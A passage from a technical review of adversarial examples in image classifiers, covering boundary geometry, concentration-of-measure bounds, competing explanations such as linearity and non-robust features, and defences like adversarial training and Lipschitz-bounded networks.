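A search that accepted any wrong class found an error closer to the panda, an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary with the indri region were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled indri. Ford and colleagues report only the poodle rate for this slice, so it is unclear whether noise changes the panda's label very often or the indri region is much smaller than a flat boundary would imply.

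The caption for their CIFAR-10 slice gives an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance of 0.081, but the formula gives 0.114 for those values. A distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, so the caption may have a misplaced decimal point. The search found an error at 0.159. Another CIFAR-10 example is easier to interpret. With an error rate of about 1.7% at σ = 0.05, the formula predicts a distance of 0.106, and the search found an error at 0.12.

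For that example, Ford and colleagues also averaged a large number of misclassified noisy copies. Each copy differs from the original by a short step across the boundary and a long sideways step in a random direction, and averaging cancels most of the sideways steps. The average was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy, and the network still misclassified it. If the errors had been in unrelated places around the image, the network would probably have classified their average correctly. I think this is more convincing than the slices because it combines many errors instead of showing two.

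### Slices that do not fit

In another slice, which passes through two noise errors, both errors lie just past the boundary, and the boundary stays far from the original image. A flat boundary would also produce this pattern, because the shortest path to it lies almost entirely outside a plane through two random errors. A different slice is harder to reconcile with a single error region, because the error found by search and the noise error belong to different classes, and the slice no longer resembles one half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface). The evidence that the errors share a region is therefore strongest for errors with the same wrong class.

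### Pockets or large regions?

Szegedy and colleagues compared the set of misclassified inputs to rarely hit pockets and to the rational numbers. A half-space of errors can be just as close to an image, and noise can hit it just as rarely, even though it is neither small nor scattered.

The rarity of errors under noise is therefore not evidence for pockets. A better test is whether the nearest error is much closer than the error rate under noise implies, because a small pocket beside an image would shorten that distance but barely change the rate. Most of Ford and colleagues' results don't show this pattern, although the error that labels the panda an indri might. Their search could also have missed pockets that no gradient leads to.

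Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, started from adversarial images and tested whether noise would move them out of the adversarial region. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a deep network for ImageNet. They then added noise of various strengths to each image, 100 times per strength, and recorded the resulting labels.

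Noise as strong as the original distortion was usually too weak to undo it. Driving the images completely out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise, especially for OverFeat. The adversarial images therefore aren't isolated points, but they needn't be deep inside the region either. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, so if an adversarial image lies past a flat boundary by just 1% of the distortion's length, noise as long as the distortion brings it back only about 6 times in 100,000.

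The original images were more stable than the adversarial ones. Tabacof and Valle concluded that the adversarial regions are less well behaved. But a single flat boundary could cause the same difference, because a search for a small distortion stops just past the boundary.

The regions also seem to extend in several directions. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes work by Tramèr and colleagues, who estimated that a contiguous space of adversarial examples has about 25 dimensions. Together, these results count strongly against the comparison with the rational numbers and against the idea that adversarial examples usually lie in isolated pockets, but they don't show that every nearby error belongs to one large region.

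### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The formula for a flat boundary is also the limiting case of a theorem about error sets of any shape. In the oldest isoperimetric inequality, a circle has the shortest perimeter among all regions of a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Among all sets with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by a fixed distance in every direction.

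Let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of an image falls in the error set E. For any distance ε, the theorem gives

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the median noisy copy is at most 0.23 from an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47 of one. These bounds hold for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary.

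The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image sits at the centre of a ball of radius 5.71, and the classifier is wrong everywhere outside the ball. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image outside the ball about 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one.

Ford and colleagues state this limit correctly in their conclusion, saying that errors in noise logically imply that noisy images have small adversarial perturbations. The broader claim in their title depends on the experiments with clean images.

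They also measured how close real networks come to the bound. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and searched for the error nearest to each copy. In all five networks, the median distance was close to the maximum possible at that network's error rate in noise. To increase this distance much, a network would therefore have to make far fewer errors in noise. For example, a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1 requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million.

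Noise training falls far short of that. A large CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### When the data themselves are concentrated

Related theorems apply the same geometry to the distribution of clean images. A distribution is concentrated if any set containing a non-negligible share of its probability lies close to nearly all the rest. If images were distributed this way, a classifier with even a small error rate on clean images would have an error near almost every image.

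Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial case in which they could prove this. Their data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. In n dimensions, a classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

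Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, that cap has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10.

A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search along the inner sphere, where every point has the same true class, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of about 0.23, so the network was not far from the best possible result.

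However, a simpler network with a quadratic formula suited to spheres learned a boundary with no errors when it had unlimited training data, so it had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on only a million points, random testing again found no errors, but adversarial examples existed.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. If the error set has a fixed probability such as 1%, the points within a short distance of it must make up at least half of the distribution, and the points within another short distance of that half make up nearly all of it. For example, if an input is made of n independent parts, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them.

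Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, removed the need for any initial errors. They assumed that a smooth function g generates images from a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, much as some image generators do. If g has Lipschitz constant L and no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

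1 − 1.25 · exp(−η²/2L²)

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The classes have to meet somewhere in the Gaussian space, and most points in that space are close to any surface that divides it into large parts.

Whether 2L is small depends on the generator. If L = 1, the generator takes 100 Gaussian numbers as input, and images are scaled to the same average length as those inputs, then a typical image has a length of about 10. A perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of that, far larger than the perturbations that fool ordinary networks. The bound also applies to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes only when the true class does, so the perturbations it guarantees need not be adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people really are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with many Gaussian inputs cannot describe natural images.

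*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) separates theorems that start from ordinary test error, including those for spheres and noisy images, from theorems that hold even for a classifier with no test error. The second kind can rest on the fact that if an attacker can turn images from two classes into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

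### Are real images concentrated?

All of these results depend on assumptions that real images may not meet. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set from the 1% of digits at one end of a direction in which digits vary strongly. The average digit was 6.59 from this set. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average digit was only 1.3 from one of its errors. The distribution of digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away as the network's were.

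*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) later measured the limit more systematically, by searching for a set that contains a fixed small share of the images and has as few others as possible within the permitted perturbation. A classifier could in principle make all its errors in such a set and be robust elsewhere. The paper reports that, in most settings, the best robust models fell far short of the limit estimated this way.

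Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by considering only half-spaces, for which the distance to every image has an exact formula. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. An ordinary network's robust accuracy at that size is 0%, and concentration of the data can't explain a gap that large.

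This doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier with 93% robust accuracy. Prescott and colleagues found a region where errors would do little harm, but a real classifier's errors may have to fall elsewhere. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) narrows the search to regions with about as much label uncertainty as those where current classifiers make mistakes. This lowered the estimated limit in every setting considered, so the limit based on concentration alone is probably too high.

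## Why do trained networks put their decision boundaries so close to ordinary images?

The dimension of the image space explains why random noise has to be much longer than a chosen perturbation to change a network's label, but not why the chosen perturbation can be so short. In the CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured, a perturbation of length 0.1 was enough to change the label for nearly half of the images.

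The loss in ordinary training depends only on the scores at the training images, so it doesn't directly penalize a decision boundary for being close to them. A network whose boundary lies 0.1 from each image can have the same loss as one whose boundary lies 5 away. There are competing explanations for why training produces the first kind of network.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. A classifier should not respond to changes too small for an ordinary image file to record, but a linear classifier does, because tiny changes with the right signs add up across the pixels. If an image has 150,528 pixel values and the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by one grey level (1/255) in the right direction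 raises the score by 5.9.

Deep networks aren't linear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts such as max(0, z) because these are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, one gradient should be enough to find a damaging perturbation. The fast gradient sign method, mentioned earlier, relies on this and adds

r = ε · sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained these results with it:

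| Classifier | Data | ε | Error | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Network of Gaussian bumps | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST perturbations are large: their ℓ2 length can reach 7, about four times what Szegedy and colleagues needed with their slower search. People can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. On a photograph of a panda, changing each value by about one grey level was enough to fool GoogLeNet.

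The network of Gaussian bumps resembles the kernel machine described earlier. It also makes many mistakes, but with almost no confidence, because its scores shrink with distance from the training digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models of this type, and every one that curved enough to resist perturbations had a high error rate on its training set. They concluded that the same property makes networks easy to train and easy to perturb.

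Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence is that different classifiers often make the same errors. If every network roughly approximates the linear classifier that fits the same data, the networks should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a maxout network and looked at those that a second classifier also got wrong. On these digits, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and a network of Gaussian bumps did so 54.3% of the time.

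However, the argument from the number of pixels is weaker than it looks, because the correct class's lead is also a sum over pixels. If we replace each pixel with a block of four identical pixels that have the same weights, a change of ε per pixel moves the score four times as far, but the lead is also four times as large, so the ε needed to change the label stays the same. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also found the formal argument unconvincing and defined classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples.

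Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis. A network of max(0, z) units is piecewise linear, and their method finds every linear piece along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its fast-gradient counterpart crossed many pieces, whereas both images would lie on the same piece if the hypothesis held strictly. On MNIST, the fast-gradient direction typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction.

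A function with many linear pieces can still be nearly linear if the pieces have similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. They differed by more than 250% on average. Images with gradients near zero can inflate this average, but a nearly linear function should give a figure close to zero.

They also found that networks trained to resist perturbations were more linear around their images, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line. This is a problem for the hypothesis because linearity then doesn't explain why some networks are vulnerable and others resistant. A linear score can still have a gentle slope relative to the lead.

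### Boundaries are close before training starts

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that a network with random weights already has a boundary close to any given input. The simplest example is a linear score w · x with random weights and no constant term. The distance from x to the boundary is ‖x‖ times the absolute value of the cosine between x and w. That absolute value is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values, so the distance is typically about ‖x‖/√d, which is the root mean square of the pixel values. If that is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the boundary is typically about 0.5 away at any resolution. Spread evenly over the pixel values, this distance is a change of 2.3 grey levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.3 on a 224 by 224 photograph.

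For a deep network, the proof takes an input of length √d and establishes three facts that hold with high probability:

- The output is no larger than some constant.
- The gradient is no shorter than some constant.
- The gradient hardly changes within a large ball around the input.

A step of constant length along the gradient then changes the sign of the output, and this length is tiny compared with √d. The third fact is the hardest to prove. The gradient changes only where units switch on or off, so the proof must bound the effect of this switching in every layer.

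The theorem applies to a fixed number of layers. If the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random network's output is almost constant, so there is no boundary nearby. The proof also requires very wide layers. For one hidden layer and CIFAR-10 images, its explicit condition requires more than 10^217 units, even with an unspecified constant set to 1. Bubeck and colleagues had earlier seen the behaviour the theorem describes in experiments with deeper random networks, so the width actually needed is presumably far lower.

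A random network hasn't learned to classify images, so the theorem describes the starting point of training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while a ResNet50 trained. The distance was small at the start, fell quickly over the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated without falling further, so training moved the boundary closer to the images.

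### Faint patterns that predict the class

A nearby boundary may also help a network classify accurately. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice, and that networks learn these patterns because training rewards only accuracy.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes y · f(x) as low as possible by changing each image within a size limit. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. One example is the faint brightness difference in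 Fawzi and colleagues' pictures of lines, which an attacker can reverse by changing every pixel by a slightly larger amount.

High accuracy can require a decision boundary close to typical images. Suppose an image yields two independent Gaussian measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is wrong 16% of the time. The most accurate classifier gives the measurements weights of 1 and 40 and is wrong only 1.3% of the time, but the distance from the average member of a class to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.125. Ilyas and colleagues analysed Gaussian classes of this kind in general and traced the vulnerability to small perturbations to a mismatch between the shape of the data and the norm that limits the size of the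 attacker's perturbations.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such useful patterns. It has four steps:

1. Choose a wrong class for each training image.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network assign the image to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class, so that to people the whole training set looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

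The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing. Suppose the fixed rule relabels every dog as a horse. A network that learned from the visible content would classify the dogs in the test set as horses and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned to recognise dogs from the perturbations in other pictures. The fixed rule also avoids an objection to the random version. Gabriel Goh showed that random relabelling lets a small amount of robust information leak into the labels, whereas under the fixed rule any robust information points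 to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the faint patterns. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until the network's last layer produced nearly the same features for both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the altered images instead, the network trained on them had almost no resistance. The training data therefore influence the adversarial distance even when the training method stays the same.

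Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from perturbations that add or remove predictive features. The theory's formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is also slightly too broad, because it can include a combination of a robust feature and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network that had learned only such combinations would have failed their test.

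It is also unclear whether people are blind to these patterns. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, used 270 networks to compute perturbations for ten noisy copies, then averaged the 2,700 results. They inverted and amplified the averages, and twelve people matched these to the right one of 20 classes 80.7% of the time, against 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations mostly subtract a faint version of the object from the picture.

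The same perturbations, at about five grey levels per value, reduced the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. So at least some of what fools many networks at once is a shape that people would recognise if it were stronger. But the averaging removes what is specific to one network, so these results are little evidence about the rest of an ordinary perturbation.

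### Directions in which images hardly vary

Other explanations start from the hypothesis that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. Training and test images would both lie near this surface, so the boundary's position away from it would hardly affect accuracy.

If the data lie on a flat sheet and the decision boundary cuts the sheet along a line, the position of that line determines the label of every point on the sheet. The angle θ between the boundary and the sheet doesn't affect these labels, whether it is a right angle or a very shallow one. An image at distance D from the line, measured along the sheet, is only D · sin θ from the boundary. With D = 5 and θ = 1°, that distance is about 0.087.

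Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt in linear classifiers to overfitting. With very strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, a linear classifier resembles one that picks the class with the nearest average image, and adversarial examples are weakest. With very little regularisation, the classifier tilts its boundary to fit the training set, and strong adversarial examples appear. The linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues fit this pattern. Very strong weight decay moved the boundary further from the digits, but it also greatly reduced accuracy.

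But a boundary can also tilt without overfitting. In the example with two measurements, the best possible boundary is strongly tilted because the direction with little variation carries real information. The analysis doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, for which *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) only conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

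*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) gives a later explanation that relies on neither overfitting nor useful information. It covers the case where all the training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training images, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The paper proves that this leaves a large gradient perpendicular to the data, and that the gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

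This extends the random-weight argument to trained networks, but only for two layers and for data that doesn't vary at all in the unused directions. Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. Weight decay should also shrink the weights left over in the unused directions.

Shamir and colleagues think training actively creates the steep slope. In their dimpled manifold model, the boundary first moves until it lies almost flat along the image surface. It then forms shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A steep slope perpendicular to the surface allows these shallow dimples to give each image a confident label. An adversarial perturbation only has to leave the surface and cross the bottom of a dimple, which would explain why it rarely resembles the target class.

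They saw both phases in toy problems, with data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For real images they needed a model of the surface, so they trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. They then searched for adversarial examples twice, once only in directions along this surface and once without restriction.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
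|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Adversarial distance along the surface, relative to the unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Length of the unrestricted perturbation, relative to its part along the surface | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Value expected for either ratio if the surface were a random subspace | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The perturbations along the surface often made visual sense. For example, one turned an aeroplane into a ship by making the grass blue. Shamir and colleagues emphasise that these perturbations had to be several times longer. But the √(d/m) law for flat boundaries predicts a similar lengthening for a random subspace of the same dimension, as the last row shows, and the measured ratios fall on both sides of that prediction. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the boundary follows the image surface.

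The autoencoders may also be too imprecise for this purpose. The reported squared error on CIFAR-10 implies that an image and its reconstruction are about 0.55 apart, and the paper gives a much larger average distance of 7.88. Both exceed the unrestricted adversarial distance of about 0.30.

### How much of the image space does a class occupy?

Salvatore and colleagues defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. This set includes images that mean nothing to people. To sample it, they started from uniform random noise and repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of the class's log probability, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step, until the probability passed 90%.

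They estimated the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal axes:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is k when the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest. Directions with little variation hardly count, so one direction with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1 give a ratio of only 3.9. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be almost equal in high dimensions. This estimate is too low unless the samples are extremely dense, so it is only a lower bound for the networks.

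| | Participation ratio, natural images of a class | Participation ratio, network's class | Neighbour estimate, natural images | Neighbour estimate, network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | about 10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 20 | over 130,000 of 150,528 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | about 20 | over 135,000 of 150,528 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

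The paper's main comparison for CIFAR-10, between 3,060 dimensions and about 20, mixes the two measures. For ImageNet, the paper used a probability threshold of 80%. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between the image and a description, about twice what real photographs usually reach. A description made of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

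They argue that a class with so many dimensions fills nearly all of the image space, so every image of another class must lie close to it. They illustrate this with a model in which the class is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of D dimensions. Its centre and the starting image are random points in the cube of possible images. Their difference has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate, so the expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is roughly

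(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second is the remaining distance in the other directions. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

The model reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 are often shorter than 0.3.

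Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, though the most robust ones still had a participation ratio of about 250. Lower-dimensional classes were also farther from both random noise and natural images. A similar comparison on ImageNet gave the same result.

Nearly all of the sampled images look like noise. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.2%, whose classes had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, produced nothing recognisable. But a network with a robust accuracy of 71.1% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80, even though the search started from noise and used no photographs.

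The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread in different directions. Strictly, every such class has the full 3,072 dimensions in every network, because the scores are continuous.

These values may also partly reflect the starting noise. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 on ImageNet, which almost exactly match the values for the two standard networks. The search seems to have stopped after barely changing the noise. This shows that each class comes very close to almost any noise image, but not that the class fills most of the space.

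Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014. Their maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of pure Gaussian noise images. Softmax regression did so on 59.8%, and the network of Gaussian bumps did so on none.

High dimension alone also doesn't make the adversarial distance small. In a linear classifier with two classes, each class occupies one side of a flat surface, so its region extends in every dimension whether that surface lies at a distance of 0.1 or 5 from the images.

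The correlation across networks doesn't show whether lower-dimensional classes cause higher robust accuracy. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by pushing the boundary away from the training images, and it could lower the dimension of the classes as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional classes. A better test would reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial examples, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

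### Which explanations can be true together?

Several of these accounts are compatible. Random starting weights could put the boundary close to the images, and training could keep it there because faint patterns improve accuracy. If those patterns lie in directions where images vary little, the boundary will also be tilted. Shamir and colleagues link the directions off the image surface to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. The classes would then extend far beyond the images that people recognise.

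The accounts differ on whether separately trained networks should share their errors. If the errors come from leftover random weights, which are different in every network, perturbations that exploit them should not transfer, and averaging several networks should weaken their effect. If the errors come from useful patterns in the data, networks should share them. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. Perturbations designed against one of the networks still gave the average an error rate of 87.9%, although the perturbations were large. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these images were the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

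Both results support the explanation based on shared patterns, as does Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 finding that perturbations can transfer between networks trained on entirely different images. Leftover weights could still explain the perturbations that fool only one network. Those may be a substantial share of all perturbations, since the shortest ones in the 2013 experiment rarely transferred.

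Shamir and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the experiment with mislabelled images. In their account, each perturbation moves an image off the surface and past the first network's boundary by about the depth of a dimple. The second network's boundary first settles along these displaced images, then bends back by about the same amount to fit the new labels. It ends up close to the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies ordinary images correctly. This explanation doesn't require the perturbations to contain useful patterns. But it seems to imply that training on any set of adversarial examples would work, and training on Nakkiran's non-transferable ones did not.

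Leaving the image surface also can't be the whole explanation. Stutz and colleagues, cited by Salvatore and colleagues, found adversarial examples on the surface itself. The two-sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues provides clearer evidence because the surface is known exactly and the search never left it.

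## Can training make a classifier smooth around its images?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its decision boundary away from the images, so researchers have tried several ways to increase that distance. Some change the training loss to penalize steep slopes or boundaries close to the images. Others restrict the network so that it cannot be steep, or take a vote over its answers on noisy copies of the image. Unlike changing the loss, restricting the network and voting can each guarantee a minimum adversarial distance for a given image.

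### Noise as a penalty on the slope

The simplest method adds fresh random noise to each training image and keeps the label. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to the loss. Suppose a network should output the number y for image x, its loss is the squared error, and the noise r has standard deviation σ per pixel value. If the noise is small, averaging over it gives approximately

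average of (f(x + r) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²

The expansion also contains a term of the same order that multiplies the curvature of f by the error f(x) − y. Bishop showed that this term vanishes when the network's output equals the average target at each input. The remaining term penalizes the squared slope of f, which expresses the smoothness prior as part of the loss.

Although the penalty contains the steepest slope, ‖∇f‖, noise training protects little against a search because the penalty's weight, σ², is small. For a CIFAR-10 image with f(x) = 1 and a slope of 10, the boundary f = 0 is about 0.1 away. Noise with σ = 0.02 adds only 0.0004 × 100 = 0.04 to the loss, while a chosen perturbation of length 0.1 would add 1. For noise to add as much, σ has to be 0.1, which gives the noise a length of about 5.5, again √d times that of the chosen perturbation. At such noise levels, Bishop's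 approximation may no longer hold.

### Searching for the worst direction during training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced the average over random directions with a search for the worst one. Their method adds to the loss

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) )

Here p(· | x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree and larger the more they differ. The formula compares the network's output at x only with its output at a nearby point, so it needs no label and the method can also use unlabelled images.

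The search cannot start at r = 0, because the divergence has its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues instead take a tiny random step, compute the gradient at that point, and rescale it to length ε. Repeating the gradient step would turn r towards the direction in which the divergence grows fastest, but they found that one round was usually enough.

Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and its score has a slope of 4. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 then produces a divergence of about 0.007. For a random perturbation of that length on a CIFAR-10 image, the average divergence is 3,072 times smaller.

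Adversarial training uses the true label instead of the network's own answer. It solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + r), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on what it found. By keeping the label y for every x + r, the method takes the label-preservation claim for granted up to size ε.

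In a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by ε‖w‖, so the loss becomes log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖ − lead)). With a lead of 2 and ‖w‖ = 4, the boundary is 0.5 from the image. If ε = 0.4, the loss is 0.51, and multiplying all the weights by ten reduces it to 0.02. If ε = 0.6, the loss is 0.91, and the same multiplication raises it to 4.0. When the boundary is within ε of the image, training therefore has to move it further than ε away, because scaling up the scores doesn't reduce the loss.

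For a deep network, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with several gradient steps per image. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, estimate that this takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. These steps can miss the worst perturbation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that training then minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so it provides no guarantees about the finished model.

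### Networks that cannot be steep

A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known limit on its steepness before training begins. The usual design makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is also 1.

By the same reasoning as for AlexNet, if the class scores have constant L in the ℓ2 norm, no perturbation shorter than

lead / (√2 · L)

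can change the answer. Classifying the image once supplies the lead, so the guarantee requires no extra computation. It says only that the answer is stable. If the answer is wrong, it stays wrong throughout the guaranteed radius.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2, but the lead falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a lead of only 0.34 to guarantee that the label stays the same within a distance of about 0.24.

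A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if no singular value of its weight matrix W exceeds 1. Designers often go further and make W orthogonal, so that it preserves all lengths. A layer that shrinks some directions is less steep in them than the bound allows, and over many layers this shrinking leaves the scores too close together to give useful radii.

There are several ways to keep W orthogonal:

- **A penalty.** The loss includes a term proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only for orthogonal matrices. In practice this brings W close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it.
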